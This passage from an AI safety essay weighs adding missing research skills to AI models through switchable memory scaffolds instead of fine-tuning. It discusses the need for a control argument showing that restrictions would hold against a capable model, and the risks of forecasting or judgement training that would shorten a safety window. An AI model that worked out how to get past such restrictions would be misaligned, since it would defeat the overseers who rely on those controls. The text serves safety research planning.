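Scaffolds suit this approach better than fine-tuning because a company can switch off a memory system, while a skill added by fine-tuning stays in the weights, including any stolen copy. OpenAI's memory system retains private reasoning that ARC Prize could not read. On the four games that Lencevicius tested, written summaries and notes provided most of the same benefit, so supervisors might be able to insist on readable memory without losing much of that benefit.

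With this arrangement, safety no longer depends on the missing skill but on the restrictions around the model. That still fits Carlsmith's definition of the window, which allows for countermeasures. But the company needs a control argument, with evidence that the restrictions would hold against a model that has the skill.

The company also has to keep the repair from spreading. A memory system that makes researchers more productive would help customers too, so the company has a commercial reason to release it. Publishing the design would let other developers copy it.

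Repairing other skills, perhaps including forecasting, might help research much more than it adds to danger. Carlsmith notes that predictions give clear numerical feedback, which people can use to train a model and check its work. Better forecasts would help companies judge the risks of their next models. They could also help someone plan an attack, but many attacks depend more on technical skill than on prediction.

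Judgement about safety proposals may be another missing skill that alignment research needs. Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE to check whether new training methods improve it. Such training could relieve a bottleneck in alignment research while giving little help to a criminal who has already chosen a target. It might also make the model better at choosing capability research projects, which would shorten the window. A developer could check for this by training a model only on safety proposals and testing it on capability research and dangerous tasks before and after.
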